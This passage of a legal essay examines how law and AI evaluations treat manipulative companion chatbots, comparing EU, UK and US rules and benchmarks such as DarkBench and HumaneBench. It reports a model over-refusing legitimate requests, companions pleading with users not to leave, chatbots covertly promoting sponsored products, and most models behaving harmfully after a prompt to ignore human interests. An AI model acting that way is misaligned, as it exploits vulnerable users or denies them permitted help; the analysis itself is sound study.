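*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that judges have always inferred, imputed and sometimes invented intent, rather than simply reporting what was in someone's mind, because they need it to allocate blame and manage risk. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly propose treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judging them by objective standards. Marks agrees that objective standards are useful but objects that the proposal assumes an answer to the harder question of when the strict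 standards for trusted advisers apply.

Ordinary contract law offers less protection against manipulation. Tjong Tjin Tai's *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* explains that it presumes free choice and regulates little beyond intimidation and unequal information, so it generally allows sellers to use presentation and sales skills. Faraoni's *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* asks whether a contract that someone signed because of AI manipulation would be valid in England, where the EU's AI Act does not apply. The answer is not obvious, because a companion chatbot can flatter a user into an annual plan without threatening or lying to him.

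Knowledge is a bigger obstacle than intent, at least for unconscionable conduct. Suppose the bereaved woman told the companion about her husband's death, and her message is on the company's servers but no employee has read it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between automated systems, Singapore's highest court held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. The software was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so it made sense to ask what its programmer had foreseen. No programmer foresaw this woman's loss, and if a court applied the same rule to a language model, it would almost never find that the company knew anything about its customers.

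In her work on corporate fault, Elise Bant instead proposes reading a company's state of mind from the systems it sets up and keeps running. A company whose system retrieves the husband's name to write a comforting reply would then struggle to deny knowing that he had died. This approach fits large organisations better than a search for one guilty employee. But Kakavas requires actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance, and it is uncertain whether an Australian court would count a stored sentence as either.

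The company could also try to show that the man decided freely, but it couldn't point to a solicitor's advice, because nobody will consult one about a companion app. An on-screen notice is a cheap but weak substitute. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, reports increasing evidence that labels disclosing the use of AI can deepen a user's trust. Character.AI displayed a disclaimer throughout the conversation with the "therapist", but the chatbot kept claiming to be a therapist. The company would have more convincing evidence if it had made the offer the next morning, outside the conversation, and the man had still accepted it.

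### Duties of loyalty

The doctrine of undue influence lets a court undo a transaction. A statute could instead set rules for how companies treat people who trust them, whether or not money changes hands. Most proposals of this kind borrow from fiduciary law, which requires trustees, lawyers and similar advisers to put another person's interests before their own within the scope of their role.

Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Digital companies know a great deal about their users. Users depend on these companies, cannot see what they do with the information, and trust them partly because the companies invite that trust. Balkin concluded that the companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's. A company could still make money from personal data, but it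 could not, like a con artist, win people's trust and then use what they reveal against them.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them, and would add specific rules for activities such as personalisation and influencing users. Including design matters for companion chatbots because the duty would then cover the plea in the goodbye example, which uses no personal data and so might fall outside a duty limited to information.

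The main criticism came from Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that a social media company that earns its money by holding users' attention cannot also be loyal to those users, because its shareholders profit from what harms users. A doctor may sometimes be tempted to overtreat, but medicine as a whole does not depend on keeping patients ill. They also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make such companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from structural reforms, such as breaking them up.

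Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a statutory duty to users would limit the pursuit of profit just as environmental law does. Andrew Tuch, another law professor, pointed out that asset managers also have shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to their clients. These replies resolve the legal conflict but not the commercial one, because a company keeps the incentive even when a statute forbids acting on it. A companion app loses money whenever a subscriber makes enough friends to cancel, yet a loyal companion would presumably have to encourage those friendships. Subscriptions are a somewhat better basis for loyalty than advertising because the user is the paying customer, but the company still makes more money when the user keeps subscribing.

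Marks has a different explanation for why the proposal never became law. Social media platforms had no defined purpose, and their users neither delegated anything meaningful to them nor were vulnerable through trust, as clients are. AI systems that companies market as advisers, therapists, agents and companions meet all three conditions, so the analogy that failed for platforms may succeed for chatbots. Marks would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies could not disclaim in their terms of service. The duty of loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance.

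The argument is most persuasive for agents that carry out tasks. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from August 2026, would classify both the underlying model's developer and the company offering the agent as fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes settings, and require them to serve the user's best interests within the delegated task. If someone asks an agent to find the cheapest suitable flight, loyalty has a clear meaning, and a hidden commission from an airline breaches it. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* has turned such duties into 47 test scenarios. It found that one model failed in its duty of loyalty by being too cautious, refusing legitimate requests to avoid exceeding its authority.

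"Best interests" is much harder to apply to companion chatbots, because nobody delegates a task to a companion and people disagree about what is good for a lonely man. He may be better off with fewer late-night conversations, or they may be the best part of his day. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) recommends fiduciary duty as a guiding principle for the design of conversational agents generally, but a designer would need a more definite rule to decide when the companion should end a late-night conversation.

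A narrower rule avoids much of this. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes separating commercial from non-commercial conversation and prohibiting undisclosed promotion within emotional exchanges. A company could follow that rule without deciding what is good for anyone. But the rule would not cover the goodbye example, where the paid plan is offered openly. A rule against making any offer during an emotional exchange would cover it, though there would be some disagreement about which exchanges are emotional.

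### Which chatbots to presume trust in

One objection to a legal presumption of trust is that many people use a chatbot as a search engine. They ask how to remove a stain, read the answer and leave. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues carried out before their trial, 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If an assistant's users followed the same pattern, a law that presumed a relationship of trust with all of them would cover the 96% who do not turn to it daily for support. Zhang and colleagues found that even on Character.AI, 40.5% of continuing users described the chatbot as a tool, assistant or system, while 42.3% described it as a supportive companion.

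How serious this is depends on what the presumption does. In equity, a broad presumption would have little effect on the provider of a search-like assistant, because it only matters when a transaction calls for explanation, and hardly anyone gives such a provider a gift that is hard to explain. A statutory duty of loyalty, by contrast, would apply to every reply, including the one about the stain, and a cautious provider might respond by refusing to recommend anything. Legislators therefore need to choose more carefully who owes a duty when that duty is more demanding.

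Calling something a tool also does not settle whether a person trusts it. Someone can correctly think of a chatbot as software and still do whatever it suggests about a pension. On average, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial saw the AI as more like a tool than a friend, yet those with warmer models relied on them more. But reliance on information alone cannot be enough to create a relationship of trust, because people have followed the advice of newspapers and textbooks for centuries without needing equity to protect them.

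Marks suggests a workable approach based on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how users in fact rely on it. Replika describes itself as "the AI companion who cares". When a company sells a product with those words, the law can fairly presume a relationship of trust from the first day, as it does between solicitor and client, even for customers who use the product as a toy. The same presumption should apply to a character that calls itself a therapist.

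General assistants need the other method, which courts of equity use for nieces and neighbours, of examining the history of the relationship. A woman may ask an assistant about tax in January and about her divorce every night in June. It would be silly to presume a relationship of trust in January, but by the end of June there might plainly be one, even though the product and its terms haven't changed.

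## Which standards the rules for AI already use

Legislators have taken little from equity so far. Their rules on manipulative AI mostly copy the vocabulary of EU consumer law, but several leave out the average consumer standard without clearly naming a replacement. Identifying the reference person therefore takes some interpretation, and that person can differ between two paragraphs of the same article.

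### Manipulative techniques under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

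The AI Act describes material distortion in much the same words as the UCPD, but it covers any decision, not only transactional ones. A chatbot that talks someone out of taking their medicine can break the rule even if nobody buys anything. The AI Act also replaces the UCPD's condition about professional diligence with one about technique, and it does not mention the average consumer.

Read literally, "a person" in Article 5(1)(a) means whoever the system influenced. The bereaved woman in the goodbye example could then rely on her own reaction to the companion's plea, even if a more circumspect user would have gone to bed. If courts read the average consumer into the article, her bias would count only if it would also sway a reasonably circumspect person, as under *Compass Banca*.

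The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act, published in February 2025, use the UCPD's concept of material distortion to help explain the same concept in the Act. EU courts have developed the UCPD concept around the average consumer, so that standard can help interpret Article 5. It is not the legal test, because the guidelines do not bind courts and the legislators copied the UCPD's phrases without its reference to the average consumer. Article 5 is most naturally read as allowing an authority with an identified victim to rely on the effect on that victim. A provider assessing a system before release has no victim yet, so it has to consider the people the system will foreseeably reach.

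The condition about technique can cover the companion's plea even though the user sees it, because recital 29 of the AI Act includes techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. Under the guidelines, "purposefully" does not require that anyone at the company meant to manipulate. It also covers systems that pick up manipulative techniques during training, for instance because human raters rewarded them. A companion app that has learned to plead because pleading keeps people online could therefore satisfy this condition even if the behaviour surprised its developers. The guidelines exclude persuasion that is transparent and respects the person's autonomy.

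### Vulnerability under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't require any particular technique, so even an honest offer could be covered if it exploited the vulnerability.

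In Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, the reference person is the vulnerable individual or "a person belonging to that group". In this respect the AI Act protects more people than Article 5(3) of the UCPD, which considers only the group's average member and applies only if the practice distorts the behaviour of that group alone. Exploiting both teenagers and people with a disability would not take a companion app outside Article 5(1)(b).

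The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities is narrower in that it omits credulity, which the UCPD includes, and has no general clause about personal circumstances. Recital 29 gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines add that temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt can count. But they exclude, in principle, situations that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, as not socially or economically specific.

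This is an odd place to draw the line, since anyone can lose a job or a husband. Under the guidelines' approach, the newly unemployed man may count as vulnerable, but the lonely widow probably does not. She could argue that widowhood is a social situation, and a court might accept that. Otherwise she has to use Article 5(1)(a), as the guidelines suggest for people in her position, and show that the plea was a manipulative technique. So the provision that deals expressly with vulnerability omits the kind that AI companions are best placed to exploit. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) refers to the AI Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependency, which seems a fair description on this point.

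### Significant harm

Under the UCPD, a distorted purchase is enough, without proof that the buyer was worse off. The AI Act also requires significant harm. Recital 29 refers to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and accepts that harm may build up over time. The guidelines tell authorities to consider the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected, and the victim's vulnerability. A susceptibility that Article 5(1)(b) does not list can therefore still matter when authorities assess harm.

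A $15 subscription would not qualify on its own. The man who spends his savings on his companion has a much better case. So does a user who stops seeing friends and becomes depressed, although an authority would struggle to prove that the app caused the depression.

The harm requirement makes the choice of reference person more important, because serious harm is often concentrated in a few people. Suppose a companion app has a million users and sends them messages when they try to say goodbye. The messages keep 999,000 users online for an extra five minutes a night and the other 1,000 for an extra three hours, an average of about 5.2 minutes. A judge who considered a typical user would find no significant harm, while a judge who considered actual users would find 1,000 people losing much of their sleep.

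It is less clear whether small losses to many people add up to significant harm. Article 5(1)(a), unlike Article 5(1)(b), mentions harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could argue that $15 a month from 100,000 manipulated users is a significant loss to the group. If courts fully accepted this argument, almost any profitable manipulation would count as significant, so they will probably require at least some users to have suffered seriously. Small losses to many users would then remain a matter for consumer law, which recital 29 describes as complementary.

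### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Article 5 applies to AI systems that people use. The AI Act has separate duties for the developers of the underlying models, who can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which concerns the most capable models, lists four risks that developers must always assess, including harmful manipulation.

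The code defines this risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It draws particular attention to conversations with many turns and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. It focuses mainly on public harms, such as damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

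The definition identifies the targets but not how resistant to manipulation they should be. "Large populations" refers to scale. A model that shifts the votes of 1% of ten million people changes 100,000 votes. An average-consumer standard would dismiss that effect because the other 99% were unmoved, and the code's definition clearly should not. High-stakes decision-makers such as ministers and central bankers, by contrast, have advisers and are probably harder to fool about the subject at hand than a typical shopper.

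Only the word "reasonably" in the code implies a reference person. Whether someone can reasonably detect an influence depends on who that person is, which the code does not specify. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. In practice, they therefore choose the reference person when they decide whom to test on.

The three recipients in the goodbye example fit the definition poorly. None of them is a high-stakes decision-maker, and a companion that exploits a few lonely people is not targeting a large population. A developer could assess harmful manipulation exactly as the code requires and learn nothing about these recipients. That limit is defensible in a code about systemic risk, but passing under the code is weak evidence that a companion app treats its customers fairly.

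### Emotional dependency in minors

Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in a May briefing for the European Parliament that the EU still had no specific legal framework for AI companions. In April, Goutbeek (2026), of the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, had argued that existing regulation was insufficient and made three proposals for the DFA. On 17 September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"), which would fill part of this gap. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* lists protecting minors from risky digital services and AI systems among its aims.

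Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains the main provision, Article 14. Providers of AI companions that minors can access would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, monitor them afterwards. This exemption could matter a good deal, because a company with only a few employees can run a companion app that reaches many children.

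Unlike the UCPD, Article 14 does not depend on a distorted decision. A child who becomes dependent on a companion may never buy anything, and there may be no identifiable moment when the companion changed the child's mind. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but the harm comes from months of them. Courts of equity examine relationships in a similar way, but they need a transaction to set aside.

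Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer play "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports. The Act's text is narrower. Roeingh points out that it bans only design choices through which companionship can turn into dependency, not companionship or emotional engagement themselves. Providers therefore have to predict when attachment becomes dependency, and Article 14 gives no clear boundary. Roeingh's examples of the grey area include a bot that acts upset when the child leaves, which is similar to the plea in the goodbye example.

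The proposal clearly protects minors, but it is unclear which minor should be the reference person. Roeingh observes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. "Likely to create" could mean likely in an average minor, in the youngest minors who can open the app, or in only a few children. The UCPD would use the average member of the group. If courts did the same here, a design that made one child in twenty dependent might be lawful, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal's purpose. It would make more sense to consider the most susceptible children a provider can foresee and set a threshold for how many of them may become dependent.

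Another rule in Article 14 avoids the problem. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it, such as after a child has mentioned suicide, so nobody would have to decide whether memory made a particular child dependent. But the rule is crude, since it would also stop a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil struggles with fractions. It may not prevent attachment either, because in the Google DeepMind trial, repeated use changed people's perceptions of a model more than personal information did.

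### Interfaces and continued use

The KIDS Act would not protect adults. Their main new protection would come from Article 3(3) of the DFA, which would make binding the Commission's view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Consumer law would then cover an adult's decision to stay up talking to the companion for another half hour because of its plea, even on the free version.

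This is a larger change for AI companions than for most products. A shopkeeper wants a sale, whereas the company behind a companion app may want another hour of conversation, with the sale coming weeks later. Article 3(3) lets an authority treat the extra hour as the effect and measure it directly. The other conditions of the general rule still apply, so the authority would still have to show that the plea impaired the average consumer's choice and fell short of professional diligence. A user who stays because the conversation is good has also made a transactional decision, and there is nothing wrong with that.

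Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces the wording to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, while Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

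Article 10(1) refers to "consumers" without the word "average". Since the DFA carries over the UCPD's substance, a court would probably still use the average consumer to decide what is likely to manipulate people. But the word "otherwise" is ambiguous. It may imply that manipulation is one way of distorting economic behaviour, in which case a company can defend a manipulative design by showing that it hardly affects the average consumer. If manipulation is instead a separate ground, the design itself may be enough to break the rule, and courts will need a definition of manipulation that does not depend on effects.

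A court would also have to decide whether a chatbot's words are part of an interface. The provision fits buttons and menus best, because a designer creates them once and every user sees the same ones. But in a companion app, the user mostly sees the conversation, and the company running the model is arguably "operating" the interface each time the model replies. It would be strange if the provision barred a company from putting "Don't leave me" on a button but allowed it to have the companion say it.

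### Banned designs

Article 10(2) refers to a list in a new Part III of Annex I, which bans ten designs in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Next Web (2026) also lists false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) describes a leaked draft that also included free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions.

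A list of this kind does not need a reference person. Suppose a companion app sends all three people in the goodbye example a notification saying "You have a new message from Anna", when there is none. The ordinary adult ignores it, the widow opens the app, and the man who has confided in it for a year was about to open it anyway. The notification is unlawful in all three cases, because its legality depends only on whether it is fake. An authority does not have to run an experiment, find a victim or decide how careful a user ought to be.

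An outright ban removes the need to choose a reference person, because the legislator has already decided that the practice is bad for enough people, and useful to so few, that nobody needs to examine its effects case by case. This works well for fake notifications, which have no honest use, but less well for emotional language. An AI companion that says "I enjoyed talking to you" may be manipulating one user and being polite to another, so banning the sentence would be silly.

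A list of prohibited designs lets companies check a design before release and protects weaker consumers without making them prove or reveal their weakness. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that existing law often already prohibits deceptive designs, but that requiring regulators to make complex assessments of unfairness has not stopped these designs from spreading. This is a strong practical argument for a list, because *Compass Banca* requires proof of a bias's effect in each specific situation.

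The main drawback of banning particular designs is that the bans cover less. A company can avoid one by changing its design slightly, and a language model can produce many versions of the same plea without anyone trying to evade the ban. The ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision might apply to an AI companion that pleads three times after the user has said goodnight, if a court treats leaving a conversation as a decision and the chat as part of the interface. It would probably not cover a single well-chosen sentence, which may be more effective, and a tester who checked only for listed designs would pass that sentence.

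The DFA has two partial remedies. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add designs to the list by delegated act, without repeating the full legislative process. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes about how far this power can go, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and Council. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, including practices unrelated to digital design. They also list Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules and might catch a company that makes a trivial change to a banned design.

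EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* also proposed a second list, of borderline tactics that the law presumes unfair unless the trader proves otherwise. This would suit chatbots well. If the list included goodbye messages that express sadness, a company could use its own experiments to show that its message does not keep people online against their wishes. An authority would start from the technique, as with a blacklist, but would still decide doubtful cases by the effects.

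### Features that encourage compulsive use

Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that the KIDS Act and the DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the DFA covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among them. The article applies if the trader designed a feature to have this effect or could reasonably have foreseen it, without proof that a particular user became compulsive.

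The resulting duty is mild, since companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring them to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. That figure is weak evidence of what the general public prefers, because respondents chose to take part and it covers only those already in favour of action.

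Article 17's remedy depends on a person much like the average consumer, although the article does not mention that standard. An off switch protects someone who notices that a feature is keeping them online, finds the setting and wants to change it. The ordinary adult in the goodbye example might do this. The man who has talked to his companion every night for a year is unlikely to, because he does not see the habit as a problem, and the widow may not want to turn the feature off because no one else asks her to stay. The people most affected by a compulsive feature are probably the least likely to disable it, so the default setting matters more for them than the off switch.

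Domínguez de Olazábal fears that, as with cookie banners, confusing controls will annoy people until politicians weaken the rules. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also warns that one of the DFA's rules could become the new cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal also raises a more serious legal risk, that a company might argue its feature cannot be manipulative under Article 10 because users could have switched it off. Parliament and Council could prevent this by adding one sentence stating that compliance with Article 17 is no defence to the other rules.

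### Agents with a conflict of interest

The DFA comes closest to equity in Article 26, which covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, says users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. Whatever setting the user chose, if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation. William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

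Under Article 26, an authority can find a breach without considering how the user reacted. A shopping agent that hides its commission on a sofa breaks the rule even if the sofa was the best one available. The rule presumes a relationship of trust because of the task the agent performs, much as the law does between solicitor and client, and it applies to careful and careless users alike. But it covers only contracts that an agent proposes, so an AI companion that persuades someone to keep talking is not a conflicted agent under the rule, although its provider's interests may conflict with the user's much more deeply.

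### State laws in the United States

American states have moved faster than the EU on AI companions, though mostly with rules about disclosure and suicide. California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they are not. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

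SB 243 uses the reasonable person standard only to decide whether someone would mistake a companion chatbot for a human. The three people in the goodbye example know what they are talking to, so this part of the law does not help them. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the principle behind slot machines, but legislators removed that rule. Users can sue under the final law, but it hardly deals with manipulation.

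New York's law took effect two months earlier, in November 2025. It defines an AI companion by features such as remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. These are sensible signs of a relationship of trust, but the law doesn't restrict how the product may use the reliance that can develop. It only requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular notices to all users that the companion is not human.

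Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, goes further. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors. These include simulating loneliness or distress when a user wants to leave, and asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. The first is almost exactly the goodbye example. An authority would not have to show that the plea kept a particular child online or would have kept an average child online.

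HB 2225 shows that a law can protect a group without making its members the reference person. It forbids a list of techniques when the user is a minor. This is much easier to apply than the KIDS Act's test of likely dependency, but it doesn't protect the bereaved woman, because she is an adult, even though she may be easier to sway that night than a cheerful seventeen-year-old.

### The rules compared

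For rules that do not name a reference person, the table gives the most likely reading.

| Rule | Reference person | Influence covered | Harm required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The person or group influenced, with the average consumer as an aid to interpretation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | In force |
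| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | A person vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploiting that vulnerability so as to materially distort behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | In force |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | None stated; targets are large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Systemic risk, mainly to public institutions and rights | Published, voluntary |
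| KIDS Act, Article 14 | A minor, without further description | Simulated relationships | Likely emotional dependency | Proposed |
| DFA, Article 10 | Probably the average consumer | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Likely deception, manipulation or material distortion | Proposed |
| DFA, Annex I, Part III | None | Ten listed designs | None | Proposed |
| DFA, Article 17 | None stated, but the off switch suits an attentive user | Features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions | None beyond intended or foreseeable compulsive use | Proposed |
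| DFA, Article 26 | None; applies to every user of the agent | Contracts proposed under a conflict of interest | None | Proposed |
| California, SB 243 | A reasonable person, for the disclosure rule only | Mistaking a chatbot for a human | None for the disclosure duty | In force |
| New York, AI companion law | None; notices go to every user | Mistaking a companion for a human | None for the notice duty | In force |
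| Washington, HB 2225 | None for the listed techniques, which the law bars for minors | Manipulative engagement techniques | None | Applies from January 2027 |

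## Whom current evaluations test manipulation on

When a law names no reference person, the test designers have to choose one. They do so when they recruit participants, invent a simulated user, or write instructions for a judge model (a language model that scores transcripts). They usually describe their choice as a sample or a prompt, so a lawyer has to work out which legal reference person it resembles.

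### Crowd workers in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. On this definition, manipulation always causes what they call process harm, even when the person ignores the attempt, because it fails to respect the person's judgement. Outcome harm occurs only if the person ends up with a belief or decision that is bad for them. The researchers used propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm.

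The participants were 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after reading the one-sided cards or chatting with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had the most effect on investments. Among participants who began neutral or already leaned towards the promoted fund, 49% strengthened their view after talking to the model when it was instructed to manipulate, 42% after talking to it without those instructions, and 17% after reading the cards. For food supplements the figures were 59%, 50% and 58%, so the model without the instructions had less effect than the cards.

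How often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) did not consistently predict how much it influenced participants (efficacy). Outside public policy, instructing the model to manipulate strengthened more participants' views on investments and changed more minds about supplements (55% against 41%). In the policy conversations, maligning other groups and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more belief change, but appeals to fear or guilt were not. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they have no propensity figure for investments, where the model was most persuasive.

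These pooled results resemble an average-consumer test in some ways. The participants were ordinary adults who were not selected for any weakness. The control group also suits a legal comparison, because its one-sided cards are much like ordinary advertising, which consumer law permits. The study therefore measures the effect a chatbot has beyond that of a sales leaflet.

But a court could not simply adopt the figures. They show how many people changed their minds, while the average consumer test also depends on how much resistance the law may expect of a reasonably circumspect person. Pooling the countries makes the figures even harder to use, because national differences can matter to the test, as in the case about the "lifting" cream, and an average over three countries may describe consumers in none of them. The study's reference person is the typical crowd worker, whose responses are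 useful evidence about the average consumer but do not define that consumer.

The study covers neither of the other two standards. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work, along with companionship, romance and mental health. Participants also had no history with the model, unlike the man who confided in his companion for a year.

Google first published results from this work in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and an accompanying safety report. The later paper added the propensity results and the detailed breakdown by subject and country. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related concepts in public documents, according to Akbulut and colleagues, who say standards for evaluating manipulation are only beginning to develop. Until developers agree on standards, a model card's claim that a model passed a manipulation test means little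 unless the card also describes the participants.

### Benchmarks without participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, meaning design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. Its 660 prompts covered six categories, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products, and encouraging users to keep coming back. Each model answered every prompt once, and three judge models checked each answer for the dark pattern being tested. They found it in 48% of answers on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

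The prompts in the user retention category come from people looking for friendship or support. In one, a person describes a terrible day, says there is nobody to talk to, and asks for encouraging words. This person is probably easier to influence than most, but the judge model does not have to consider that. It is instructed to judge whether the chatbot attempts to "foster a sense of friendship with the user", potentially leading to more use.

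That question sets a much stricter standard than consumer law does. A reply can fail without impairing anyone's choice or changing a decision and, because of the word "potentially", without anyone having used the chatbot for longer. A kind reply to a lonely person can fail, and an AI companion would fail almost by definition. If the judge model were asked whether the reply would keep a reasonably circumspect adult talking against their wishes, most kind replies would pass. If it were asked the same about someone whose husband died last month, some of those replies might fail again. The transcript would be identical in all three cases, so the wording of the judge model's instructions largely sets the standard, as Article 5 of the UCPD does in court.

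Judge models also interpret the same instructions differently. On identical answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found dark patterns in 32%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 43% and GPT-4o in 48%, the headline figure. For user retention, the rates were 49%, 73% and 77% respectively. A developer could halve its model's apparent manipulation rate by switching judges. GPT-4's retention score, for example, was 65% with GPT-4o as judge and 27% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

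Akbulut and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their judge model. Its labels matched those of experts on 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, they agreed with the judge model slightly more often than chance would predict, and with laypeople no more often than chance. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide whether manipulation is what experts recognise or what ordinary users recognise. Courts face the same choice when they decide whether to order an expert report or a survey.

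HumaneBench tests for well-being more broadly, putting 800 scenarios to each model. Rumage (2025) describes the benchmark's developer, Building Humane Technology, as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but that 67% began to act harmfully after a simple prompt inviting them to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well under stress. This result shows how easily a business could turn a model against its customers, but not which customers would be affected.

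In *Can AI Be Humane?*, Building Humane Tech says it hopes HumaneBench will become "the standard for measuring how AI feels to humans". That is ambitious for a test of single replies. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, a post by the benchmark's developer, concedes that single replies cannot show how a model's helpfulness changes over a relationship, or whether the model fosters dependence.

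### Shopping experiments

The purchase experiments come closest to what consumer law regulates. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans in January and February 2026 to choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were really sponsored, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who had noticed no promotion.

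| How the sponsored books appeared | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted by a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
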